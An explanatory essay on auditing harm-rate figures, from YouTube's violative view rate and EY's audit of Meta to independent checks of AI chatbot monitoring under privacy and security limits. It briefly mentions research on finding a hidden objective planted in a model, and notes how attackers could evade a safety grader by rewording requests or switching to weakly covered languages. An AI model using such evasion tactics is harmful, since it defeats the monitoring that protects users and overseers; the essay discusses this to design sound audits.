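Social media companies have more experience than AI developers with publishing estimates of how common harm is. In April 2021, YouTube introduced its *violative view rate*, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. It estimated the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, down more than 70% from three years earlier. YouTube draws a sample of viewed videos and has its own reviewers judge them by its own rules, so the rate can rise when YouTube makes a rule stricter.

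An auditor could check such a rate at several depths. The shallowest check is to repeat the calculation and confirm that the company followed its own procedure. Suppose the company's reviewers examine 10,000 views and find 17 of rule-breaking videos, but miss eight others. Repeating the calculation would confirm a rate of 0.17%. To discover that it should be 0.25%, the auditor would need independent reviewers to judge the same videos again. Neither check would find harms that the rules overlook.

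Meta's best-known audit was of the shallower kind. Meta hired the accounting firm EY to assess the figures in its rule enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021, including the prevalence of several kinds of harmful content. EY concluded that the figures were fairly stated and that Meta's internal controls worked. The audit made invented or carelessly calculated figures much less likely. But EY used Meta's own criteria, so its opinion doesn't show that Meta's definitions capture the harm that users care about.

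The Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms, including YouTube, to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditors check whether the platform complies with the Act, a much wider task than verifying one rate. These audits may soon matter for chatbots too. The European Parliament and Council made the existing risk assessments and audits of very large platforms and search engines the starting point for examining AI systems that are part of them.

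### How much should outsiders see?

Auditors often need more than a company's summary. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access to it failed. Outsiders checking a chatbot's harm rate face a similar problem. They can test a model on public conversations, but they can't find out what the grader missed in private ones.

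Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access to conversations. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and most never agreed to let an auditor read them. German and colleagues warn that when a file describes only a few cases, details such as age and place can identify people even without names. The harms that matter most are often rare, so files about them may carry this risk.

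Security is a second concern. If a developer published its grader's instructions, people could learn to word dangerous requests so that the grader missed them. Publishing detailed results could also help attackers. For example, an attacker who saw that the grader catches 90% of cases in English and 60% in other languages would know to switch languages.

Expert review is expensive. If experts need three minutes per conversation, reading 10,000 takes 500 hours, or $50,000 per estimate at $100 an hour. An auditor could re-label a tenth of them for about $5,000, which a large developer can easily afford but a small one may not. A company that honestly reports hundreds of thousands of users in distress also attracts headlines and possibly lawsuits, which a rival avoids if it never measured the problem. Rao and colleagues found the same worry about legal exposure in the literature, along with the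 wish to protect trade secrets.

Most of these objections are to releasing the conversations and the grader's instructions, so they don't justify withholding everything. Totals such as "experts re-read 1,000 flagged conversations and confirmed 445" reveal nothing about any user and little that would help an attacker. A developer can publish these totals with each rate, along with all earlier published versions of the rate and the date of every change to the grader.

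An auditor can check the monitoring system from inside the developer's own systems. The auditor should choose the random sample, because a company that picks its own examples can leave out those that make it look bad. Software then removes names and other identifying details from the conversations, and independent experts label them on the developer's computers. Only the counts leave those computers. The software will still miss some personal information, so the sample should be no larger than the estimate requires, and the experts should be bound by the same confidentiality rules as the company's staff. If a result would help attackers, such as which languages the grader handles worst, the developer can share it with the auditor and the regulator and wait to publish it until it has fixed the problem.
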